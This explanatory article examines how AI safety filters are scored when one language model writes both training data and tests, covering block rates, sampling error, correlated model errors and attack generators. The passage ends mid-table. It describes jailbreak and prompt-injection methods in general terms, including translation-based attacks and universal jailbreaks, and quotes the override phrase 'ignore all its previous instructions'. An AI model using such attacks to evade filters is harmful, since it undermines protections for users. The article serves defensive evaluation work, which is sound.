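# When an AI system writes both a safety filter and the tests that judge it

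## What does it mean for one AI system to write a filter and its tests?

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a program that blocks harmful requests to an AI model or harmful answers from it. Most filters are classifiers, usually fairly small models that developers train to sort text into harmful and harmless. Training takes a very large number of labelled examples, testing takes additional ones, and many developers now have language models write both sets. Sometimes the same model writes both. The filter's test score then depends on how good the filter is and on what sort of test that model tends to write, and a reader can't separate the two from the score alone.

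### What a filter does and how developers score it

An input filter reads the user's request before the AI model does. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, describes one. The filter labels each request safe or unsafe and names the part of the policy that the request breaks. The surrounding application then decides whether to block the request, log it or send it to a person. An output filter reads the model's answer instead, so it can catch harm that was not evident in the request. For example, an AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as a web browser) may pick up hostile instructions from a web page halfway through an innocent task.

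Developers score a filter with two rates. The block rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of harmful test cases that the filter stops. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops. Neither means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a block rate of 100%. Cases are difficult when harmful and harmless requests look alike. An attacker and a network defender may ask about malware in much the same words, and a filter that relies on vocabulary will treat them the same way.

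Most filters give each text a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both the block rate and the false positive rate, so a developer can improve the block rate without improving the filter. The HaloGuard team sets a separate threshold for each category of harm, so that the filter can block more readily in the most dangerous categories.

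Developers divide their examples into three sets so that they can measure the filter fairly. They train the filter on the training set and keep the other two sets out of training, using the validation set for choices such as the threshold and the holdout set to measure the finished filter. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) used 20% of its 480 model-written queries only to choose thresholds and computed every reported score on the other 80%. Scoring the filter on the queries used to choose the threshold would have inflated its scores, because the threshold was picked to suit those queries.

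Synthetic data (examples that a model writes) is harder to divide into training and test sets, because a model tends to produce many versions of one idea. In the HaloGuard data, a single harmful request can have a harmless twin on the same topic, several disguised versions and translations into other languages. The developers therefore keep each group in a single set. If the harmful request were in the training set and its twin in the test set, the filter might score well just by recognising the topic. Grouping deals with near-copies, but it doesn't change the fact that a single process wrote all the groups.

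### From a written policy to a score

In the usual pipeline, a language model turns a written policy into harmful and harmless examples, and the developer trains a filter on them. A model then writes attacks, and the developer scores the filter against them, revises it and scores it again. HaloGuard's method of generating training data from a written policy comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025.

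*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to follow the data from start to finish. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, built the filter to protect AI agents. Its policy lists 185 kinds of attack or dangerous output, 160 in requests and 25 in answers, including attempts to override an agent's instructions, steal passwords or make the agent delete files.

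The developers gave each entry on the list to 74 openly available language models and asked them to write pairs of texts, one harmful and one harmless but similar on the surface. For an attack that tells an agent to ignore all its previous instructions, the harmless text might be a user asking it to ignore the previous question and start on a new topic. With 160 entries and 74 models, there were up to 11,840 prompts for requests alone. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, then read each text, wrote out an analysis and assigned a label. The developers discarded any text whose label didn't match the intended one.

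In a second round, the developers used the surviving harmful texts as seeds for further variations and kept about 1,000 of these per entry. A translation model then translated the English texts into 132 other languages. Finally, Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model of the same generation, relabelled everything, and the developers discarded any item whose label changed. This left 935,405 requests, a little over half of them harmless, and 274,034 answers.

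The developers used this data to train four small Qwen3.5 models, which have 0.8 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each can write a full risk analysis, which takes several seconds. A faster mode for live traffic uses small add-on classifiers to score the text for each broad type of harm in about 50 milliseconds. In the published tests, this mode counted a text as unsafe if any score was above 0.5.

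Li and colleagues ran the same pipeline again to build two of their three test sets. They wrote new prompt templates and risk scenario descriptions, replaced the two-model check on labels with a majority vote of seven models, and removed any test case that nearly duplicated a training example. The changes did not include new writing models. On the resulting 63,431 requests, the largest filter in its fast mode blocked 98.7% of the harmful ones. The developers report precision (the share of blocked requests that were harmful) instead of the false positive rate, but precision and the make-up of the test set together imply that the filter also blocked roughly 1,800 of the 33,957 harmless requests, or 5.4%.

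New templates and the removal of duplicates make it unlikely that the filter memorised the test, and seven votes give better labels than two. But these precautions don't change where the test cases come from. The developers acknowledge that "self-evaluation bias may inflate results" on two of the three test sets, because one team built those sets, the list of risks and the training data. They assembled the third set from five public benchmarks.

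Their account stops at a finished filter. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, an October 2026 talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju on the website of the security-conference organiser SecWest, describes the full loop. Software agents keep writing new attacks and wrap them in layers of jailbreak, meaning phrasings designed to make a model give answers it is meant to refuse. The agents send these attacks through the live filter and look for any it misses. Confirmed misses go into the next round of training, together with legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocked. A new version is released only if its block rate holds up and its false positives stay within a set limit.

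### Where the same model can enter

One model can do three jobs on the testing side of this process. It can write the test inputs. It can act as grader, deciding which test cases are harmful or whether an attack succeeded. After the tests are scored, it can also revise the filter or write new training examples for it.

A pipeline may share a model at one of these points and not at another. In the HaloGuard project, the attacks come from an open competition that rewards people for the quality and novelty of their attacks. Competitors have four days a week to attack an agent behind the filter, and the developers spend the other three retraining the filter on the attacks that worked. The language model's role is mostly to grade the results, and the developers limit its use even for that. When an attack aims to steal a password or key, they compare the agent's output with the real secret character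 by character, because an attacker might fool a grading model with a made-up one.

SingGuard-NSFA used some of the same models to produce its training data and to label its test. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-397B labelled the training data and were also on the panel of seven that labelled the test. Six of the seven panel members were also among the 74 models that wrote the training examples.

How much this matters depends on what the two sides share. They are closest when the same trained model, with the same weights, works on both. If Qwen3.5-122B mistakes some type of harmful request for a harmless one, it will make that mistake in the training data and again when it votes on the test, although the other six voters can overrule it there.

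A filter and its tests are more loosely linked when they come from different models in the same family. Models from one developer usually share much of their training data and methods, so they may make similar mistakes even though their weights differ. The SingGuard filter is a small Qwen model that learned from labels by large Qwen models, and three of the seven voters on the test labels are also Qwen models. If those three made the same mistake about a harmful request, the other four would all have to get it right for the test to carry the correct label.

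Two sides can also have no model in common and still work from the same prompt or the same list of risks. The SingGuard list leaves out threats that a single message cannot reveal. By the developers' own count it covers 8 of the 17 threats to AI agents in a catalogue from OWASP, a security non-profit. The other nine were never targets for the training data or for the purpose-built tests, whichever models did the writing. (Some of them, such as weak audit logs, are nothing a text filter could catch anyway.)

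Mazza and Levi (2026), of the company Plurai, tried to reduce this last dependence in *BARRED*. They train filters for rules that individual businesses set, using only synthetic data. Their synthetic test still used the same rule and a procedure much like the one that produced the training data, but with new starting examples and a new breakdown of the topic, and a person checked every case. They also added a second test set of human-curated cases, so readers can compare the filter's scores on the two sets.

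### Why developers work this way

The most obvious reason is that real attacks are scarce. A team building a new filter has usually seen few or none, and after release, attacks arrive rarely and unpredictably. Bolloju's team started with no collection of attacks. It used a model to write harmful prompts across a structured list of goals and disguises, checked the labels with an automated judge, and trained a working classifier on the results.

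Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, report a similar shortage at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and add that human labelling is slow and expensive at the scale training requires. For a search tool over financial reports, they took 500 harmless queries from the logs and had a model write 500 unsafe ones. Their test sets, however, contained only real queries that people had labelled. This is the better design, but it made the test sets small. The test for the search tool had 114 unsafe queries, and the one for a second product, a customer-service chatbot, had 46. With 46 cases, each miss lowers the block rate by about two percentage points.

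Speed also matters, especially for narrow rules. One rule Mazza and Levi worked with forbids a customer-service agent to reveal the GPS location of individual employees. The public benchmark they started from had 22 test dialogues for that rule. Their method needs only a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples, so a company that changes its policy can generate new data without collecting and labelling conversations again.

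Privacy and secrecy can rule out real data. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that the company built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency could not share classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs and some example prompts, and Anthropic generated test cases from the examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 test cases. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the agency's list served both to train and to test the classifier.

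The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in this test and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic also gives an overall accuracy of 96.2%, and the three figures together imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real traffic, nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. In live use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, and a second tool that reviewed flagged conversations in groups had to clear them. It also caught test attacks by Anthropic staff who did not know it was there. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice.

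The nuclear classifier also went through several rounds, in which Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts, sent the results to the agency and refined the classifier in response. Careful engineers work like this, but it exposes a filter to two faults that can make its score on self-written tests misleading. First, because the same source produced the filter and the tests, the tests may be unrepresentative and leave out the attacks that the filter misses. Second, developers may reuse the tests so often that the filter comes to fit one test set (adaptive overfitting), which raises its score without improving protection against new attacks.

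## What does a block rate on self-written tests measure?

A block rate on self-written tests estimates how often the filter would stop new attacks that the same model writes from the same instructions. Those attacks make up the generator's distribution. A safety claim is about the target distribution, the mix of inputs the filter will receive in use. The filter's block rates on the two distributions can differ widely, and the developer can't tell by how much from the test results alone.

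Statisticians usually treat a test as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population and uses the score to estimate the average over that population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy", or accuracy on all the similar questions that could have been in the set. For self-written tests, those are the questions the generator might have written, so even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would describe only the generator's distribution of questions.

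### Sampling error and distribution difference

The error in a safety claim is the reported block rate minus the true block rate on the target distribution. It is the sum of two parts:

- Sampling error: the reported rate minus the filter's rate on the generator's distribution.
- Distribution difference: the filter's rate on the generator's distribution minus its rate on the target distribution.

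Sampling error comes from chance in which tests the generator wrote. With n independent tests and a block rate of p, its typical size (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Using a hundred times as many tests makes the standard error ten times smaller but doesn't change the distribution difference.

Suppose a filter blocks 980 of 1,000 self-written attacks, or 98%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error, runs from about 96.9% to 98.8%. Attacks can be grouped into families that work in the same way, such as translation or role-play. Suppose 40% of real attacks belong to families that the generator never writes, and the filter blocks only 40% of those attacks but 98% of the rest. The true block rate is then 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 40% = 74.8%, so the filter misses about one real attack in four, rather than the one in fifty it missed in the test.

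With 100,000 tests and the same score, the interval would extend less than 0.1 points either side of 98%, but it would still be 23 points away from the true rate. The extra 99,000 tests would make the developer more confident in the estimate without reducing its error.

In this example, the distribution difference is the share of real attacks that the generator never writes multiplied by the gap in block rates, or 0.4 × (98 − 40) = 23.2 points. A family of attacks may have little effect on the average if it is rare, even if the filter misses all of it, or if it is common but the filter handles it nearly as well as the rest. The false positive rate can also differ between synthetic tests and live use. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, had no false positives in its synthetic test but had some in live use.

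A large sample can still give a badly wrong estimate, as surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the US show. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count. One recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, though its margin of error was too small to see on a chart. Another surveyed about 1,000 people and was about 4 points off. It recruited by post from a list of home addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. The Facebook sample had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, but this explained only part of its error.

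Bradley and colleagues also calculated that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have matched the Facebook survey's accuracy in April 2021. By the same measure, the self-written tests in the example are as accurate as three or four real attacks picked at random, whether there are 1,000 tests or 100,000. Thirty such attacks would give a typical error of about 8 points, a third of the error from the 100,000 tests.

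The survey researchers could measure the bias because they had an official count to compare with. Developers have no such count for attacks on a filter, since an attack that gets through may go unnoticed.

### Why near-duplicates count for less

Self-written tests often provide less information than the same number of independent tests, even about the generator's own distribution. The formula for sampling error assumes that the tests are independent. But a model that fills in 50 templates with different details produces groups of similar tests, and a filter that blocks one test in a group will probably block the others.

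Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. For 1,000 tests from 50 templates, m is 20. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 tests are as informative as about 95 independent ones. The interval around a score of 98% then runs from about 93% to a little over 99%.

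Writing more variations of the same templates barely helps. With 50 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests cannot exceed 100, however many variations the model writes, unless it also adds new templates.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations within groups of students between 0 and 0.2. Tests made from templates can be far more correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. That gives a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error rose from 1.2 points to 7.5. The scores of three leading models were too close for the benchmark to separate them.

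Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect directly by drawing many sets of 100 school maths problems and measuring how much a model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary 95% interval, which does not account for the grouping, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

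Grouping loses less information when the members of a group have little in common. Qiu also looked at programming tasks from a dozen software projects, where the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random. Few developers can guess the correlation in advance, so they need to measure it. The SingGuard filter's 63,431 test requests came from a list of 160 kinds of attack. If the requests were spread evenly over the list, there would be about 400 of each kind, and a correlation of 0.1 within each kind would make the full set equivalent to about 1,600 requests picked at random.

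Standard corrections for grouped tests include the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends, which were three times as large as the ordinary ones on one reading test. But these corrections compare groups with each other. When all forty programming tasks in Qiu's study came from a single project, an interval built by resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Similarly, a developer whose tests all come from one generator can measure how scores vary between that generator's templates, but not how they would vary between generators.

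### What no failures can show

When a filter's block rate on a test is 100%, the standard error is zero, so the usual confidence interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, has no width and is useless. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Other methods, such as the Wilson interval, still give a sensible range.

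If n tests produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. A filter with no misses in 1,000 tests could still have a miss rate of up to 0.3%.

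The rule holds only if the tests are independent. If the 1,000 tests came from the 50 templates above, they would count as about 95 independent tests, and the limit would be about 3.2%. The tests must also come from the population the claim is about. A filter could block all 1,000 self-written attacks and still miss 60% of the attacks in families the generator never writes.

A clean result also means little if failures could have gone unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before accepting a report of none. In a filter test, noticing failures depends on the grader. The rule also requires the filter to be finished before the test. If the developer finds ten misses, retrains the filter on them and reruns the same test, the rule doesn't apply to a clean second result.

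Testing for rare failures requires a very large number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change someone's mind about a system. A system that fails on 0.5% of harmful prompts is about 14 times as likely as one that fails on 1% to get through 520 of them, the size of a well-known public test set, without a failure. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only about 1.3, so a clean run gives almost no reason to prefer either failure rate. Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the same strength of evidence requires ten times as many tests.

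### Why an average is a weak guide to a determined attacker

A block rate weights each attack by how often it appears in the tests, but an attacker can pick the attacks that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate, the opposite of a block rate, has a clear meaning only once the researcher has specified the attackers' goals, their resources and how many attempts they get. The paper cites a published comparison that allowed one jailbreak method 392 attempts and its rival only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

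They also asked Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 160 questions without any jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a high level of randomness. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study that sampled one answer per question reported 31% for the same model and questions, but the two studies used different judges.

A classifier normally gives the same text the same verdict, so an attacker has to change the wording between attempts. These attempts are not independent. If they were, and each new version had a 2% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker with 50 versions would succeed 64% of the time. An attacker who stays within a family that the filter handles well may fail with every version, but attackers can learn from their failures and try something else. In the worked example, an attacker who switches to the families missing from the tests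 gets through on the first attempt 60% of the time.

Attackers can also reuse and share methods that work. The most valuable is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Once people share one, the target distribution changes. If every attacker in the example switched to the missing families, the true block rate would fall from 74.8% to 40% without any change to the filter, while the score on the self-written tests would stay at 98%.

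*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) notes that even a low failure rate across millions of interactions a day gives people who keep trying a steady supply of harmful answers.

A determined search can therefore be better evidence than a large fixed test. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence that the system is strong as about 4,400 fixed-test prompts without a failure would be that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. These rates are invented for illustration, and few developers know the real ones for their own attackers. A campaign that succeeds equally often against weak and strong systems provides no evidence of which one it faced.

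### The threat-model coverage gap

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) calls one source of the distribution difference the "threat-model coverage gap". A threat model is the list of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers, and the gap is the difference between the population it was written for and the population that will use the system. Gaikwad argues that automated attackers search a given list faster and more cheaply than people do, but that a more thorough search won't reveal what the list omits. The omissions follow a pattern, because the people who write the lists mostly work in English and in a few countries.

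Gaikwad tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, with 75 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 4%. Machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. The published significance test (p = 0.0013) assumes that the 375 requests are independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Even if the five translations of a request always succeeded or failed together, the comparison would be 7 in 75 against 0 in 75, and the same test would still give a p-value of about 0.007.

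In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), 35 of 259 prompts that models had handled safely in English drew unsafe answers in Hausa. That figure leaves out prompts that drew unsafe answers in English but safe ones in Hausa. A small classifier labelled all the answers, and no native speaker checked them, so some of the 35 may be labelling mistakes.

The effect on a block rate depends on what share of real attacks fall in the gap. If half of all attacks were in languages like these, a 9.3-point difference would lower the average by about 4.7 points.

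Gaikwad supports the argument with two examples from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so doctors learned about doses and side effects mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases, the testing was sound for the people included but did not reveal the risks to everyone else.

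The medical comparison fits well but understates the problem for filters. Attackers look for whatever a filter handles badly, and drug trials have no equivalent. A developer may also never have heard of an attack that is missing from the tests, whereas medical researchers could name the groups they had left out.

Cryptographers spent years proving that codes were mathematically secure. Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that criminals exploited faulty equipment, careless installation and bank staff procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Later work showed how to recover a secret key by timing a device's calculations or by causing errors in its hardware.

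Gaikwad concludes from both histories that the remedy came from outside the original community, but this part of the argument is weaker. The papers on timing and hardware errors appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, two of the main conferences in cryptography, so the field was at least open to widening its own threat model. In medicine, the FDA itself reversed the exclusion it had introduced. Both histories support the narrower conclusion that progress came from asking a different question rather than repeating the existing tests more thoroughly. Outsiders may be more likely to ask such a question, but neither history rules out that insiders, or models told to look beyond the list, could ask it too.

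Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if, for example, an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators do.

### What average block rates are good for

Averages are still useful for comparing filters. If two filters face the same tests, a developer can compare them test by test, which removes much of the sampling error. Suppose one filter blocks 980 of 1,000 attacks and another blocks 970, missing the same 20 as the first plus 10 others. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a difference of 1 point with an interval from −0.4 to 2.4, so either filter could be better. Comparing them test by test narrows the interval to between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

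Two results are comparable only if the tests, attacks and graders are the same. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, an increase of 7.6 percentage points. An earlier version had found an increase of 19.8 points. According to the report, the smaller increase should not be treated as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and graders had all changed.

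Self-written tests make it harder to compare filters fairly. The distribution difference cancels out only if it affects both filters about equally, and a filter trained on the generator's data may gain more from that generator's tests than a competitor does. The vaccine surveys had a similar problem. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the designers of one of the surveys, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, such as tracking trends. That is reasonable, but Bradley and colleagues had found that the errors grew between January and May, which distorted the trend too. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate also barely matched the official one. Self-written tests are more reliable for comparing two versions of one filter trained on data from the same source.

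Averages are also a good measure of how a filter handles ordinary misuse, where people make a harmful request in plain words and give up if the filter stops them. These people don't search for weak points, so the mix of requests changes slowly, and the failures are often common enough for a test of moderate size to detect. Kaur calculates that if a system fails on 1% of prompts, about 300 independent prompts will reveal at least one failure 95% of the time. The test prompts still have to resemble what these people type.

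## Why would a filter and its tests miss the same attacks?

A test set that leaves out some attacks can give a fair estimate of the filter's block rate, as long as the omissions are unrelated to which attacks the filter blocks. The estimate will be too high if the test writer tends to leave out the same attacks that the filter misses. This can happen unintentionally whenever an attack is both hard to think of and hard to recognise.

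### How much the overlap hides

Let m(x) be the chance that the filter misses an attack x, and o(x) the chance that the test writer omits it, so that nothing like it appears in the tests. A failure stays hidden if both happen. If the two events are independent for any particular attack, the chance of both is m(x) × o(x). Averaging this over the target distribution gives the share of real attacks that are hidden failures:

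E[m × o] = E[m] × E[o] + Cov(m, o)

E means the average over all attacks. The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second term, the covariance, is positive if the writer tends to omit the attacks that the filter tends to miss, and negative if the writer tends to include them.

Suppose the filter misses 10% of attacks and the AI system leaves 10% of attacks out of the tests. If the two groups are unrelated, 1% of attacks are both missed by the filter and absent from the tests. If the two groups are the same, that share rises to 10%, and the filter gets a perfect score on its tests.

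Partial overlap can also hide most failures. Suppose 90% of attacks are of familiar kinds, and the filter misses 2% of these while the writer leaves 2% out of the tests. For the other 10% of attacks, both figures are 82%. Overall, the filter still misses 10% of attacks and the writer still omits 10%, but 6.8% of all attacks are now both missed and omitted. The filter therefore misses only 3.6% of the attacks in its tests, compared with 10% in use.

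The 6.4-point gap is the distribution difference again. If the writer produces the attacks it covers in their real proportions, the difference equals the covariance divided by the share of attacks covered, here 0.058 / 0.9. In the earlier example, where the writer never produced 40% of real attacks, the covariance is 0.139, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the same 23.2 points. If the covariance is zero, so is the difference, however many attacks the writer omits.

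### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. Engineers often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, which would make joint failures extremely rare.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this was too optimistic. Their model gives each input a difficulty, which is the chance that a program picked at random from all the programs people might write would fail on it. The chance that two independently picked programs both fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. So unless every input is equally difficult, the programs fail together more often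 than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by two different methods. In their version, a covariance replaces the variance, as in the formula for hidden failures. A covariance can be negative, so programs written by methods with opposite weaknesses could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

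In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

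Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently at the 99% confidence level. A later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one per million.

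The programs often failed on the same inputs because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Similarly, a filter and a test writer can miss the same attacks without sharing a particular flaw.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the technique, and several former students objected that the experiment had used casual classroom programming and too little testing. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to UCLA's and also found that the programs did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had the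 stronger argument on this point, although neither experiment shows how much failures would overlap in another kind of program.

Measuring the overlap is hard when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

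Knight and Leveson connect programs that fail together to a program and a test set with the same gap, though the two cases are not quite the same. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. Their explanation is that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, the people who construct the test data are likely to make them too.

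### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this approach again. How much reliability they gain depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

On multiple-choice questions, models tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if models chose at random among the wrong answers. On the second, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

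Models from the same company agreed more on their wrong answers, by about 7 points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a link between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging whether models share mistakes, because some wrong answers tempt nearly everyone. Errors in an answer key will also make good models seem to err together when they are all right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the result by its maximum possible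 value. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 is the maximum. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

The same researchers trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, similar to how a filter learns from a labelling model. The larger models improved more when they had less in common with the smaller ones at the start. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but a weaker link remained after the researchers accounted for them.

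Later studies measure how often a whole group of newer models fails at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for near-duplicate tests, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation.

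*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often all the models fail together. Leading models had largely mastered the benchmark the problems came from, and a few of the 17 may reflect wrong answer keys or marking errors, which would count against every model.

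A low correlation doesn't guarantee few joint errors, because each model's own error rate matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

which is the formula for hidden failures with a second model's errors in place of the writer's omissions. They tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the joint errors came from the first term,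 which the correlation does not affect. For a filter, this means that a test writer from another family could hide just as many failures if it also omitted more attacks.

All of these studies are about mistakes in answering questions someone else wrote. They show that models share weaknesses, but what a test writer omits depends on what it produces when it has to write the questions itself.

### Attack generators that repeat themselves

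Models that generate attacks can produce a very narrow range of them unless they are rewarded for variety. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to write prompts that would make a larger one, GPT-2-xl, produce toxic text. The training rewarded prompts that worked, and it rewarded variety. GPT-2-xl produced toxic text 31% of the time with the resulting prompts, and less than 1% of the time without them. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, the generator wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them worked.

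Those models are old and weak by current standards, and a failure this complete is easier to notice than a milder loss of variety. Even with the reward for variety, the successful prompts still clustered around a few subjects, such as men and women, homosexuality and the police. The reward spreads prompts across the kinds of attack the generator already produces, but it can't reveal which kinds are missing altogether.

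Using several generators may not widen the range as much as expected. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do.

### Separating self-bias from difficulty

If a filter scores higher on its own tests than on someone else's, the reason may be self-bias, or the other tests may simply be harder. A crossed comparison can separate the two. It takes two filters, each with its own tests, and runs both filters on both sets. Suppose the block rates, in percent, are as follows:

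| | A's tests | B's tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
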